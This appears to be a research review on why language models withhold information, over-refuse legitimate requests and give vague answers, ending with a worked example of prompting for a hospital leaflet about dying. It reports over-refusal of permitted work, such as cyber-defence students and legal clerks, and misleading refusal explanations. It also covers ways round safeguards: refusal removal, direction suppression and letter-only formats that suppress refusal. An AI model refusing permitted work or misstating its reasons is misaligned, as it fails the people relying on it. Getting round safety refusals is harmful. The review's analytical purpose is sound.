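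It is harder to show that a model doesn't know a fact than to show that it does, because another method might always recover the fact. If the researchers had stopped at ten ordinary answers, Qwen3-VL-8B would have seemed not to know most of the facts on the list. The 6.6% of facts that it never mentioned even after honesty training may be unknown to it or just harder to recover.

Questioning a model in more than one language can show whether it has information that it withholds. Frank found that GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 of his sensitive questions accurately and in detail in English but refused questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong in Chinese, so it plainly had the information.

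A model's judgement of its own answers is also evidence of what it knows. Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its earlier answers as if another model had written them, and it flagged 81% of the untruthful answers and 8% of the truthful ones. This is weaker evidence than a correct account, since a model might recognise a false claim without being able to say what really happened. Asking a model directly about its own answer was less reliable. When asked whether its last answer contained inaccurate or biased statements, Qwen3-VL-8B said yes for 21% of its untruthful answers and 52% of its truthful ones.

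Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and the reasoning can contain material that the answer lacks. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had suppressed articles. The model gave no answer on 12 topics (1.9%). On another 72 (11.1%), the topic's key terms appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, which never happened with 20 comparison topics. But the key terms came from the question, so finding them in the reasoning shows that the model had registered the topic and is only weak evidence of which facts it knew. In a second test, a related model wrote a new answer from the same reasoning, and words in it such as "fact" and "transparency" were often missing from DeepSeek-R1's answer. This is stronger evidence of withheld content, although the related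 model may have added material.

When a model refuses, its internal state may help show whether it lacks the knowledge or is following a policy. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports that both kinds of refusal share a direction but differ in the model's later stages, where knowledge-based refusals align with uncertainty and safety-based ones with safety rules. Whether the same method works on answers that omit something without saying so is an open question.

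Interfering with a model can also make it look ignorant. Frank suppressed a direction associated with political sensitivity in Qwen3-8B, and the refusals stopped. But the model named the wrong event in 39% of its answers, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and was accurate in only 1%. Someone who saw only the modified model might conclude that it had never learned about Tiananmen. Across three other models, suppression barely changed the number of accurate answers, from 15 of 32 to 17.

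### Is political censorship a special case?

One objection is that withholding might be peculiar to censored models, because training a model to censor politics may be quite different from training it to refuse help with violence. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in the country concerned. Chinese-developed models refused more often when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. Requests that could help people organise were refused more often than requests that only expressed an opinion, even when the organising was peaceful and supported the government. General caution about harm would not produce this pattern. Frank's measurements also support the objection, because the directions for political sensitivity and safety refusal were close to perpendicular in four of five models.

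The refusal-removal result seems to conflict with this. Refusal removal normally starts by comparing harmful and harmless requests, yet it made Qwen3-32B more informative about Chinese politics. That could mean the two kinds of restriction overlap in this model. However, the modified copy had also received some light training to repair damage, which may explain the improvement. In preliminary tests, even training on ordinary chat examples made the models more truthful.

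It is also unclear how far deliberate censorship explains the false answers. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that state-controlled media appear in training data and can shift a model's answers. A model that has learned both the official account and a more accurate one might give either, even if it was never trained to hide the accurate one. Chinese models also don't all behave alike. According to a blog summary of *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, GLM, MiMo and Kimi scored high on the same questions from the start.

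The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to safety training, and safety-trained models may not state falsehoods the way censored models do. Censorship often comes with an official account that a model can repeat in place of the facts. Safety training usually has no approved false version of, say, a drug's side effects, so a safety-trained model seems more likely to leave information out than to deny it.

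Models do omit information on subjects other than politics. In Gringras's medical study, models gave doctors information that they left out for patients, so ignorance can't explain the omissions.

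## How does the wording of a request affect whether it is refused?

People sometimes get a model to answer a harmful request by disguising it, which is one kind of bypass. Wording can also lead to the opposite error, over-refusal, where a model refuses a legitimate request that it may answer if phrased differently.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process. Python is a programming language, and killing a process means stopping a running program. A reader who knew neither term might think the programmer wanted to kill a snake.

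### From XSTest to harder tests

XSTest (2023), the classic test of over-refusal, consists of 250 safe prompts written by hand to resemble unsafe ones. The paper concluded that a main cause of false refusals was *lexical overfitting*, in which a model gives too much weight to particular words.

Large commercial models now answer nearly all of XSTest. Jordan (2026) sent XSTest and nine other public test sets to six of these models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. The table shows refusals that the models wrote themselves, counted only when two judges agreed.

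| Test of harmless prompts | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4% (three models) | 2.8% (GPT-5 mini) |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 6.2% (Claude Opus 5) | 32.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| FalseReject | 15.2% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 45.2% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |

So these models still over-refuse, although XSTest no longer detects much of it. An automated process wrote the OR-Bench prompts, and some that are labelled harmless may not be, in which case refusing them was justified. The newer rates may therefore overstate over-refusal.

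The table also leaves out prompts blocked by filters. On OR-Bench-Hard, Anthropic's filter blocked another 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the model's apparent over-refusal. Opus 5's own refusal rate is the lowest of the six models, but its rate is only the fourth lowest when blocked prompts are included.

### Student defenders and the word "exploit"

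Test prompts are artificial and differ from what people ask for at work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an authorised event where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from the defenders. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

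Defenders have to talk about attacks, and this seems to have made models more likely to refuse their requests. The researchers listed 11 terms that attackers commonly use, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained one of these terms and 11.2% of the rest. The two groups contain different requests written by students, so those with attack terms may have asked for riskier things, although the paper describes the groups as semantically equivalent.

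Refusal also varied by task. Models most often refused requests about system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to break into), at 43.8%, followed by malware analysis at 34.3% and vulnerability assessment at 22.7%. They refused no requests about log analysis. The rate for hardening is surprising, since hardening a system involves no attack.

The way the researchers detected refusals may explain part of this result. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a set list, which included "I can't help" but also "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". Good answers may well contain the last two phrases, and they would have been counted as refusals. For example, an answer about malware might call a file potentially malicious, and an answer about hardening might explain what an open port could be used for.

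Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The phrase search had marked 50% of them as refusals, while the human majority marked 35%, and the two agreed on 80%. These figures imply that the search wrongly marked about 35 responses as refusals and missed about 5 real ones. If the same error rates held throughout the data, the true refusal rates would be about 23% for requests with attack terms and 12% for the rest, so requests with these terms would be refused about twice as often, not 2.7 times. The gap could be smaller still if the false matches were concentrated in answers about attacks, as the search phrases suggest. The same correction would lower the refusal rate for system hardening to about 31%.

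### Words or meaning?

A model may refuse a request because it reacts to a word such as "exploit", or because it understands the request and judges it too close to an attack. Campbell and colleagues tried to find out which fault these models had by training classifiers to predict refusals from different kinds of information. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

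A classifier that predicted refusals using only whether a request contained attack terms or a statement of authorisation scored 0.572. Another scored 0.827 using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar lists for similar texts. The researchers concluded that refusals depend on how close a request is in meaning to harmful content, and not just on keywords.

That may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The reported averages imply that only about 5% of the requests contained any of the 11 terms. The terms can't help rank the other 95%, so a classifier that relies on them will score poorly however strong their effect is. At the study's refusal rates, the terms alone would give an AUC of about 0.54, even though requests that contain them are refused at nearly three times the rate of those that don't. Embeddings also reflect vocabulary as well as meaning.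 For example, the word "ransomware" would affect an embedding, although it is not one of the 11 terms.

A second test looked at each request's ten nearest neighbours, the requests with the most similar embeddings. For refused requests, 32.7% of the neighbours were also refused, compared with 12.3% for answered ones, so refusals cluster among similar requests. But similar requests tend to share words as well as meaning, so this test has the same weakness as the first. Closeness to a refused request is also far from decisive, because about two thirds of the neighbours of refused requests were answered.

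Researchers would have to change a request's words and keep its meaning to tell which of the two causes a refusal. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process but will explain how to stop one, the word "kill" caused the refusal. Studies of wording and studies of training can both be designed this way, and the clearest evidence so far comes from studies of training.

### How stock refusals teach a model to react to words

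Kim and Kim, who linked over-refusal to stock apologies in training data, also tested whether an apology ties refusal to particular words. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests with responses that gave only the reasons for not helping. They then made five more versions, each with a refusal statement added to the roughly 51 responses to requests containing one word, such as "shoot". They asked every version 50 harmless questions about each word, such as where to shoot a good photo.

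| Word in the harmless question | Answered, no refusal statements in training | Answered, statements tied to this word | Answered, statements tied to another word (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 83.0% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 82.5% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42.0% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 65.5% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 88.5% |

For four of the words, the model answered fewer harmless questions when the statements were tied to that word, and about as many as before when they were tied to another. The exception was "money", whose rate fell sharply whichever word the statements were tied to, so most of that drop was not specific to the word. With 50 questions per word, a single answer changes the rate by 2 percentage points, so the smaller differences could be chance. Still, this is much better evidence that the model reacts to words than the security study provides, because only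 the added statement changed while the reasons in the training examples stayed the same.

The wording of the refusal statement matters less than one might expect. When Kim and Kim replaced it with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered 44% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 39% for the original statement and 71% for reasons alone. The replacement phrase is unrelated to safety, so having a fixed opening must itself cause some of the drop. Using 15 different refusal statements raised the figure to 55%, and moving the statement from the start of the response to the end raised it to 60%.

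One explanation is that when every refusal starts with the same sentence, the model can reduce its training loss on the first few words by associating alarming vocabulary with that sentence, without learning what makes a request harmful. To examine this, the researchers looked at which parts of 79 safe prompts most influenced how each model began its response. For the model trained on statements and reasons, the most influential part was a risky word in 61% of cases and a meaningless fragment in 30%. For the model trained on reasons alone, it was a meaningful part of the question in all but one case.

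The model answered more safe prompts when the reasons it was trained on were specific. It answered 80% when the reasons named the requested act, such as counterfeiting, and 66% when they mentioned only "this kind of behavior." With the specific reasons, it also complied with slightly more harmful requests, 4% and 5% on two test sets, up from 3% and 2% with the vague reasons.

Examples in the prompt can also produce this effect, without any change to the training. When the researchers gave the untrained base model a few worked examples, it answered 52% of the safe prompts if the safety examples included a refusal statement and 81% if they gave only reasons.

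### Does it help to say who you are?

People who receive a false refusal often try explaining themselves. In the security competition, students who said they were authorised or on the defending team had a higher refusal rate than the others (21.8% compared with 11.6%). Students may have explained themselves mainly when a request sounded suspicious, so this comparison can't show that the explanation caused the refusals.

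Campbell and colleagues therefore had a model rewrite refused requests to remove the statement of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but they didn't resend the original requests unchanged as a control, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from the rewriting. Some refused requests would get an answer if the user sent them again. In Jordan's tests of newer models, between 2% and 15% of refused harmless prompts got a mixture of refusals and answers over four more attempts, and looser counting rules gave higher figures.

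Its most striking figure is a 50% refusal rate for requests that contained both an attack term and a statement of authorisation, but there were only about ten such requests, judging by the reported averages.

A controlled test has since produced a similar result in another profession. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with about eight billion weights or fewer, which a court or law firm might run on its own computers to keep case files private. Each model received 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, first alone and then after a sentence claiming the user was a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a national supreme court. Each claim significantly increased refusals in Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus, a Swiss model. Qwen 3 refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts when they were sent alone, and its refusals barely changed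 when either claim was added.

They then tested the models on a real legal task, extracting the key information from 1,652 paragraphs of facts in Swiss criminal judgments, in three languages. The table shows refusal rates without and with the sentence about the supreme court.

| Model | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 18.8% → 69.0% | 12.5% → 23.4% | 25.6% → 28.5% |
| Apertus | 1.4% → 3.9% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 0.8% → 2.5% |
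| Gemma 4 | 0.5% → 0.1% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.2% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.4% |

The added sentence must have caused the increases, because the paragraphs and the task stayed the same. The size of the effect depended heavily on the model and the language. For a clerk working in English, introducing herself would have led Llama to refuse half of the paragraphs but made no noticeable difference with Gemma.

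It is less clear why the sentence had this effect. The comparison did not include an irrelevant introduction of the same length, such as a claim to be a gardener, so the effect may not depend on authority. Mentioning a court may also have made the models treat the task as legal advice, which they often learn to decline. Campbell and colleagues also suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models may have learned to distrust such claims because people use them to get around refusals. Neither study tested these explanations, and neither shows how the large commercial models of 2026 respond to an honest statement of someone's job.

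### A letter or a written answer

The form of answer a prompt requests can matter as much as the question. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compared two ways of asking the same 3,668 questions about hazardous knowledge. The first used the usual multiple-choice format and told the model to reply with a single letter. The second removed the four options and asked for a written answer. The researchers reworded the 23% of questions that did not make sense without the options.

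Llama-3.1-8B refused about 10% of the open questions and Qwen3-8B about 1%, but both almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. Llama rarely refused the multiple-choice version even of questions it refused in most of its ten open attempts. It chose the correct letter about as often on those questions as on ones it never refused, so it had not refused them for lack of knowledge.

The researchers then tested which part of the format was responsible, using 154 questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended. They measured the probability that its response would begin with "I", the first word of nearly all its refusals. With the question and four options but no instruction, this probability was about 0.5. Adding a sentence that said the question was multiple choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding the instruction to reply with only a letter reduced it to about 0.05,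 so the instruction largely prevented the refusals that remained with the options alone.

The instruction also seems to keep refusal from developing inside Llama. The answer letter became fixed partway through the model's computation, and the model's internal state stayed much further from the refusal direction than for the open version of the same question. This kind of evidence was weak for Qwen.

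Answering a multiple-choice question with a letter picks out one of four statements the user already has, while a written answer has to supply the information, so a model could reasonably treat the two requests differently. The result is mostly a warning about testing, because a high score on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge shows that a model has the knowledge but is little evidence of whether it would refuse an ordinary question. The study covers two small models, but the paper also cites work by Gringras in which switching formats moved scores on other safety tests by 5 to 20 percentage points.

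### Neutral and provocative facts

*Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (Sanchez, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B-Base on 31 facts about subjects that the Chinese government censors, sorted into four levels from neutral to provocative. The model passed on a fact if it gave the true statement a higher probability than any of the false ones.

| Level | Facts passed |
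|---|---|
| Neutral | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| Pointed | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Accusatory | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Provocative | 1 of 5 (20%) |

The neutral and provocative items about Tiananmen state different facts, although according to the paper, the model expresses or suppresses the same knowledge depending on how it is framed. The neutral item states that the government sent soldiers against civilian protesters in 1989, and the provocative one states that the authorities censor discussion of the massacre today. A model could easily have learned the first fact and not the second.

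Longer statements also tend to score worse, because the score is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the words and each word lowers the total. If the true statements were longer than the false ones at some levels, the model would have failed more often there for that reason alone.

The drop from 89% to 20% therefore doesn't show that provocative wording hides facts. It isn't evidence about refusal either, because the model never had to respond to a request. A fair test would ask about one fact, such as the shooting at Amritsar, in several tones. "Who ordered the soldiers to fire?" and "Which butcher had those people gunned down?" have the same answer, so a difference in refusals between them would come from the wording.

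### The same words about a different country

The Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Meta's platforms, kept the wording of requests fixed and changed their subject. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, researchers asked ten commercial models in March 2026 to write a protest flyer and a satirical poem about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions. Five of the jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The study calls the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) permissive.

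The models refused 14% of requests about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The researchers sent the requests in English from an Australian internet address, so the user's location does not explain the gap. They also switched off the cloud services' filters. Their broad definition of refusal included some responses that count as deflection in this report, such as a poem with no criticism in it.

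The average gap between permissive and restrictive jurisdictions came from only some of the models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, which refused 16% of requests for permissive jurisdictions and 59% for restrictive ones, and Llama 4 Maverick, which refused 0% and 30%. GPT-5.2 refused nearly the same share for both (23% and 24%), and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests.

A country's laws may not explain the refusals. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate although it protects political speech, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five requested flyers about President Erdoğan of Turkey. With only five jurisdictions in each group, other differences between the groups could matter as much as their laws. The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause, which might be the training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions.

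The gap between permissive and restrictive jurisdictions also depended on what the user asked for. The models refused 41% of requests for a yes-or-no opinion of a leader in both groups. When asked for material that justified or depicted violence against leaders, they refused 94% of requests for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones. They refused to write flyers more often than poems, which fits what Liu and colleagues found about requests to help people organise.

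The models' explanations for refusing would have misled anyone who used them to reword a request. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer about Xi Jinping on the grounds that it couldn't do so for him "or any other political leader", but it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

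## How does the wording of an instruction affect how concrete the answer is?

Suppose a hospital wants a leaflet for the relatives of dying patients. A model will normally agree to write one, but the leaflet may be too vague to help anyone. The instruction can have several parts, and each might affect how much detail the model gives.

| Part of the instruction | Example for the leaflet |
|---|---|
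| Facts to include | "Say that there may be pauses between breaths." |
| Audience | "Write for adults who have never seen anyone die." |
| Purpose | "Help them recognise changes that are normal." |
| Register (how formal, blunt or gentle the language is) | "Be direct and calm." |
| Format | "Put each change under a short heading." |
| Length | "Write about 200 words." |
| Examples | A passage from a leaflet that the hospital likes |
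| Positive or negative form | "Write 'died'" or "Don't write 'passed away'" |

*Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found that 18.2% of the instructions in prompts collected from real software state the central task, while the rest give guidance on things like style, limits and format. Researchers have rarely tested these parts of a prompt separately. The best evidence is about specifying which facts to include, specifying the length, and phrasing instructions positively or negatively.

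### Naming the facts

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested what happens when a prompt omits something its writer wants. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. One travel requirement was to warn about the weather. They put ten of the 20 in each prompt and rotated them so that every requirement was sometimes stated and sometimes left out.

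Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which three models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the models still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This was true of 70.7% of format requirements but only 22.9% of conditional ones, which, like the weather warning, apply only in some situations. A model will therefore probably add headings to the leaflet without being asked, but it is more likely to leave out a fact about a dying person's skin.

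Stating everything also has a drawback, because models tend to meet each requirement less often when a prompt contains many. With a single requirement in the prompt, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19, the average was 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. Some of the requirements conflicted with each other, but the models also met others less often for no obvious reason. GPT-4o's rate of using analogies and examples, which would have made its explanations more concrete, fell by 81.3%. These models date from 2024, and five facts are far fewer than 19 requirements, so a current model can probably handle the leaflet.

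*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) also found that making prompts more specific helps only up to a point. Across 20 models, moving from a very unspecific prompt to a moderately specific one raised an automatic score by 16.7%, but quality ratings rose only from 3.70 to 3.80. With the most specific prompts, the ratings fell to 3.64.

### Audience, purpose and register

Naming a reader can change a text a great deal, but the clearest figures come from a system that does more than reword a prompt. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) tested groups of cooperating models that wrote explanations for particular readers. Other models then ranked the explanations. The version written for patients scored +6.27 when the judges ranked texts for patients and −4.88 when they ranked for data scientists. Texts written for no particular reader scored near the average for both. A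 system that only used accessible language ranked fairly well for patients, but below the versions written for them. These scores measure preference, not how many facts each version contained.

The evidence on wording alone is mostly practitioner experience. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) aimed to have a model answer questions at five levels of difficulty. It tried generic levels and named audiences, and settled on names such as "college student".

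Stating a purpose may make an answer more concrete because it determines which facts are worth including. For example, a relative who wonders whether a pause in breathing is normal needs different facts from one who has to register the death. *X+Slides* (2026), a test of how well models make slides for different readers, similarly assumes that specialists want evidence and caveats while learners want examples and step-by-step explanations. But this is an assumption built into the test, and it doesn't show that stating a purpose makes answers more concrete.

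Advice on register comes mainly from people who write for the public. DWP Digital's *designing content for people dealing with a death* (2020), British government guidance, tells writers to use "died" instead of "passed away" and warns that euphemisms are harder to understand, especially for people whose first language isn't English. Ferrara and colleagues gave the model no instruction about tone, so their paraphrasing study doesn't show whether models reliably follow such advice.

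There is little evidence about sample passages either. Kim and Kim's worked examples changed how often a base model refused, which suggests that examples can strongly influence a model, but the experiment didn't measure how detailed the answers were.

### Saying what to write or what to avoid

About 31% of the prompts in *Prompts in the Wild* contain at least one negative instruction. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording by stating the same requirement in different ways. In the experiment closest to the leaflet, an answer had to contain a given word exactly once. Six models did this 77.4% of the time with a positive instruction, 55.3% with a prohibition and 44.3% with an instruction about what to avoid. When they failed, they had usually left the word out.

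The effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a small effect in the opposite direction, while the two small OpenAI models, DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Small all did much worse. The study tested its strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on exact word counts but did not include them in this comparison.

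Negation explains only part of the effect of wording. When nine models had to write an exact number of words, they succeeded 54.9% of the time with the standard positive instruction and 33.8% of the time when it was worded with "avoid". A positive instruction that put the number at the end of the sentence did almost as badly, at 36.7%. In a test that required a strict data format, the "avoid" wording did better than the positive one (20.6% against 13.1%).

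These negative instructions were also roundabout ways of asking for something, unlike a simple ban on a word. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested simple bans on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The model gave one-word answers to 2,500 prompts, such as one about the capital of France, each with an instruction not to use the expected word. It broke the ban in 5% of answers when it had been less than 20% likely to use the word without the ban, and in 44% when it had been at least 80% likely. Even so, the ban considerably reduced use of the word.

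Naming the banned word may occasionally make a model more likely to use it. In 27% of the failures, the instruction had raised the word's probability. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports this rebound as a general pattern. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), which examined models' internal states, did not consistently find it. A banned concept remained detectable in those states, but less so than one the prompt simply mentioned.

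Rana's test is harder than writing a leaflet because the banned word was usually the only right answer, whereas "died" can easily replace "passed away". Supplying the replacement may matter more than avoiding negative wording. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes attempts to stop a model's assigned personality from affecting unrelated answers. An instruction that stated what to do by default worked in more cases than a bare prohibition. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) likewise suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y". In that study, compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower when a requirement conflicted with the model's usual way of writing code. So "write 'died' instead of 'passed away'" is probably a better instruction than "avoid euphemisms", although neither study tested this on prose.

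### A leaflet about dying

Harrison (2025), in *Understanding Care in the Last Days of life*, a leaflet from a British hospital, describes changes that relatives may notice. Five of them are:

1. The person may need less food and drink.
2. They may lose the ability to swallow safely.
3. There may be pauses between their breaths.
4. Their skin may become pale, moist and cool.
5. They may become drowsy and then unconscious, for hours or days.

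Someone who wanted a similar leaflet might tell a model to "write sensitively about end of life", or might give a fuller instruction: "Write for adults sitting with a dying relative. Include these five changes. Use the words 'die', 'dying' and 'death'." The table shows constructed answers to these two instructions and to two in between. No model wrote them, so they illustrate the scoring and are not evidence of how models behave.

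An answer gets one point for each change that a relative could recognise from the description. The last column counts phrases that stand in for "die", "dying" or "death".

| Instruction | Constructed answer | Facts | Euphemisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write sensitively about end of life" | "As your loved one nears the end of their journey, you may notice gentle changes. Every farewell is different. Be kind to yourself, and know that we will be beside you both when they slip away." | 0 of 5 | 3 |
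| Names the plain words only | "Your relative is dying. Every death is different, and watching someone die is hard. You will notice changes in their body. Ask a nurse about anything that worries you." | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Names the five facts only | "As your loved one nears the end of their journey, they may need less food and drink and lose the ability to swallow safely. There may be pauses between breaths. Their skin may become pale, moist and cool. They may grow drowsy, then be unconscious for hours or days before they pass away." | 5 of 5 | 2 |
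| Names the audience, the facts and the plain words | "A dying person may need less food and drink and lose the ability to swallow safely. There may be pauses between breaths. The skin may become pale, moist and cool. The person may become drowsy, then unconscious for hours or days before they die." | 5 of 5 | 0 |

The second and fourth answers are equally blunt, but of the two, only the fourth would prepare someone for a pause in breathing. The third would too, despite its euphemisms. Distinguishing the fourth answer from the other two therefore requires counting both euphemisms and facts.

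The short instruction may also lead to euphemism, because "end of life" is an indirect phrase and a model might copy the user's register. *Cultures of Practice*, a study of doctors' conversations, classed "He may be approaching the end of his life" as an oblique reference to death.

Detail and plainness are also separate in human writing and speech. *Guidance for family about comfort care in dementia* compared versions of a family booklet from six countries or regions and found that they differed in how much medical detail they gave and in how explicit their tone was. *Characterizing the Language Used to Discuss Death in Family Meetings* (Barlet, Barks and colleagues, 2022) analysed 33 meetings between hospital staff and the parents of critically ill babies. Of 406 references to death, 92% used a euphemism. Staff most often used medical jargon, a category that included concrete descriptions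 of what might happen to the body. One clinician said that a baby's heart rate might drop and not recover, which is specific but doesn't say that the baby would die. In another meeting, a mother told the doctor, "I want you to say it," after a 350-word description of her baby's episodes of slow heartbeat.

Some people don't want to hear the word "death". In *Culturally Informed Communication of Neonatal Death in Chinese Neonatal Intensive Care Units*, all the clinicians interviewed avoided it when they told families, and one called using it cold-blooded. A hospital has to decide which words suit its readers, but it can ask for the same five facts either way.

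A leaflet could also score 5 and still be incomplete. According to *Can the ‘Deathbed Etiquette’ guide support friends and family*, bereaved people want written guidance on what to do immediately after a death, which none of the five facts covers.

### Why vivid writing may contain no facts

Suppose the hospital found the leaflet dull and asked for a more vivid one. A model might write, "Each precious breath grows softer, like a tide slipping back from a silent shore." This sentence creates a mood but would score zero. "There may be pauses between breaths" has no imagery, but it lets relatives know what they may notice.

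One likely reason is that adding adjectives takes less knowledge than adding facts. "Precious" and "silent" can go into almost any sentence about dying, while a new fact about breathing has to come from the model's training or from the prompt. The word "vivid" also describes an effect on the reader, not what the reader should learn, so adding adjectives is a reasonable way to comply.

Researchers who grade stories already distinguish concrete detail from empty ornament. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) scores precise sensory detail on one scale and purple prose on another, with the worst score for writing in which "ornament substitutes for substance". The grading guide in *POLARIS* (2026) penalises language that sounds plausible but means nothing on inspection. Neither guide measures how often a request for vividness causes this fault, so the evidence for that link is still practitioners'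 experience. It seems safer to ask for what a relative would see or hear, and to supply a source for it, than to ask for vividness.

### Invented detail as the cost of asking for more

A request for more detail can also produce false claims that sound real. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people, changing only the requested length. An automatic checker split each biography into single facts and looked them up. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500 words. For 140 other subjects, such as viruses, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

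The text added to a longer answer is less accurate than the drop of four percentage points in the average suggests. Suppose a 100-word biography contains 20 facts and a 500-word one contains 100. At the measured rates, the short one would have 18.9 true facts and 1.1 false ones on average, and the long one would have 90.5 and 9.5. The extra 400 words would therefore add 71.6 true facts and 8.4 false ones, so about one in ten of the new facts would be wrong, compared with one in 18 in the short version. The longer version may be better for a reader who can check the facts, but it is a poor choice for a frightened relative.

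Zhao and colleagues tested whether early mistakes led to later ones by putting a false birth date in the opening sentence of each biography and having the model continue. The rest was about as accurate as before (91.2%, compared with 90.8%). Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several, which suggests that it uses its most reliable facts first and less reliable ones later. They call this *facts exhaustion*.

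The decline may be smaller than measured. The checker relied on Wikipedia and one Google search per fact, and it agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time. If the later facts are more obscure, it would probably miss more of the true ones.

Asking for a longer answer is also a poor way to get detail. *LIFEBench* (2025) found that models generally follow length instructions unreliably, especially for long texts. A model that reaches the target may have padded its answer, a fault that the grading guide in *Eye of Judgement* (2025) describes as rambling to reach the required number of characters. Asking for a short answer is risky too. In *Phare* (2025), instructions to be concise lowered models' success at rejecting false claims by up to 20%, with a significant effect in 11 of 17 models. A very short answer may not have room for the sentence or two needed to correct a mistaken belief.

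The riskiest request for the leaflet would be one for more precision than the source gives. Harrison mentions pauses between breaths but doesn't say how long they last. If the hospital asked how long a pause typically lasts, a model without a reliable figure might make one up, and a relative timing the pauses might call for help at the wrong moment.

A vaguer statement is sometimes more honest. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes a method that keeps details the model is confident about and makes uncertain ones more general. A model unsure how long a person usually stays unconscious could write "hours or days" instead of "about 36 hours". The result may look like softening, but the aim is to avoid error. The paper also points out that grading instructions, for both people and models, often favour specific responses. Graders who follow them without checking the facts could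 reward invented details.

### What wording cannot do

The fuller leaflet instruction also gave the model the facts, so a score of five shows only that the model can copy them into readable prose. To test whether the model can supply the facts itself, the hospital would have to ask for the physical changes that relatives may notice, without listing those changes in the instruction. Neither rewording an instruction nor removing refusals can supply a fact that the model never learned, such as the ward's telephone number.

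Telling a model to be accurate doesn't solve this problem. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) addresses it by letting users choose how much accuracy to demand, with some loss of detail. It reports that, at the strictest setting, a model trained for the purpose produced answers with only verified facts 23.6% of the time, while methods without that training never did.

Wording affects style more, but unevenly. Li and colleagues compared versions of a model at different stages of training, and also gave the base model an instruction like the one the later versions received. For continuations of *New Yorker* stories, the instruction alone reduced variation in style by about three quarters. But it did not reproduce the later versions' general loss of intense emotion, which the researchers attribute to training.

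When a prompt leaves something unspecified, the answer depends on the model's defaults, which can change without notice. Yang and colleagues found that when OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, it became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text if the prompt didn't ask for it. Some defaults are widespread. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models with human writers and found that each model differed on 15 to 23 of 24 style features, and that the models used far more headings and numbered lists than the human writers. The study doesn't show how well an explicit instruction would correct these differences.

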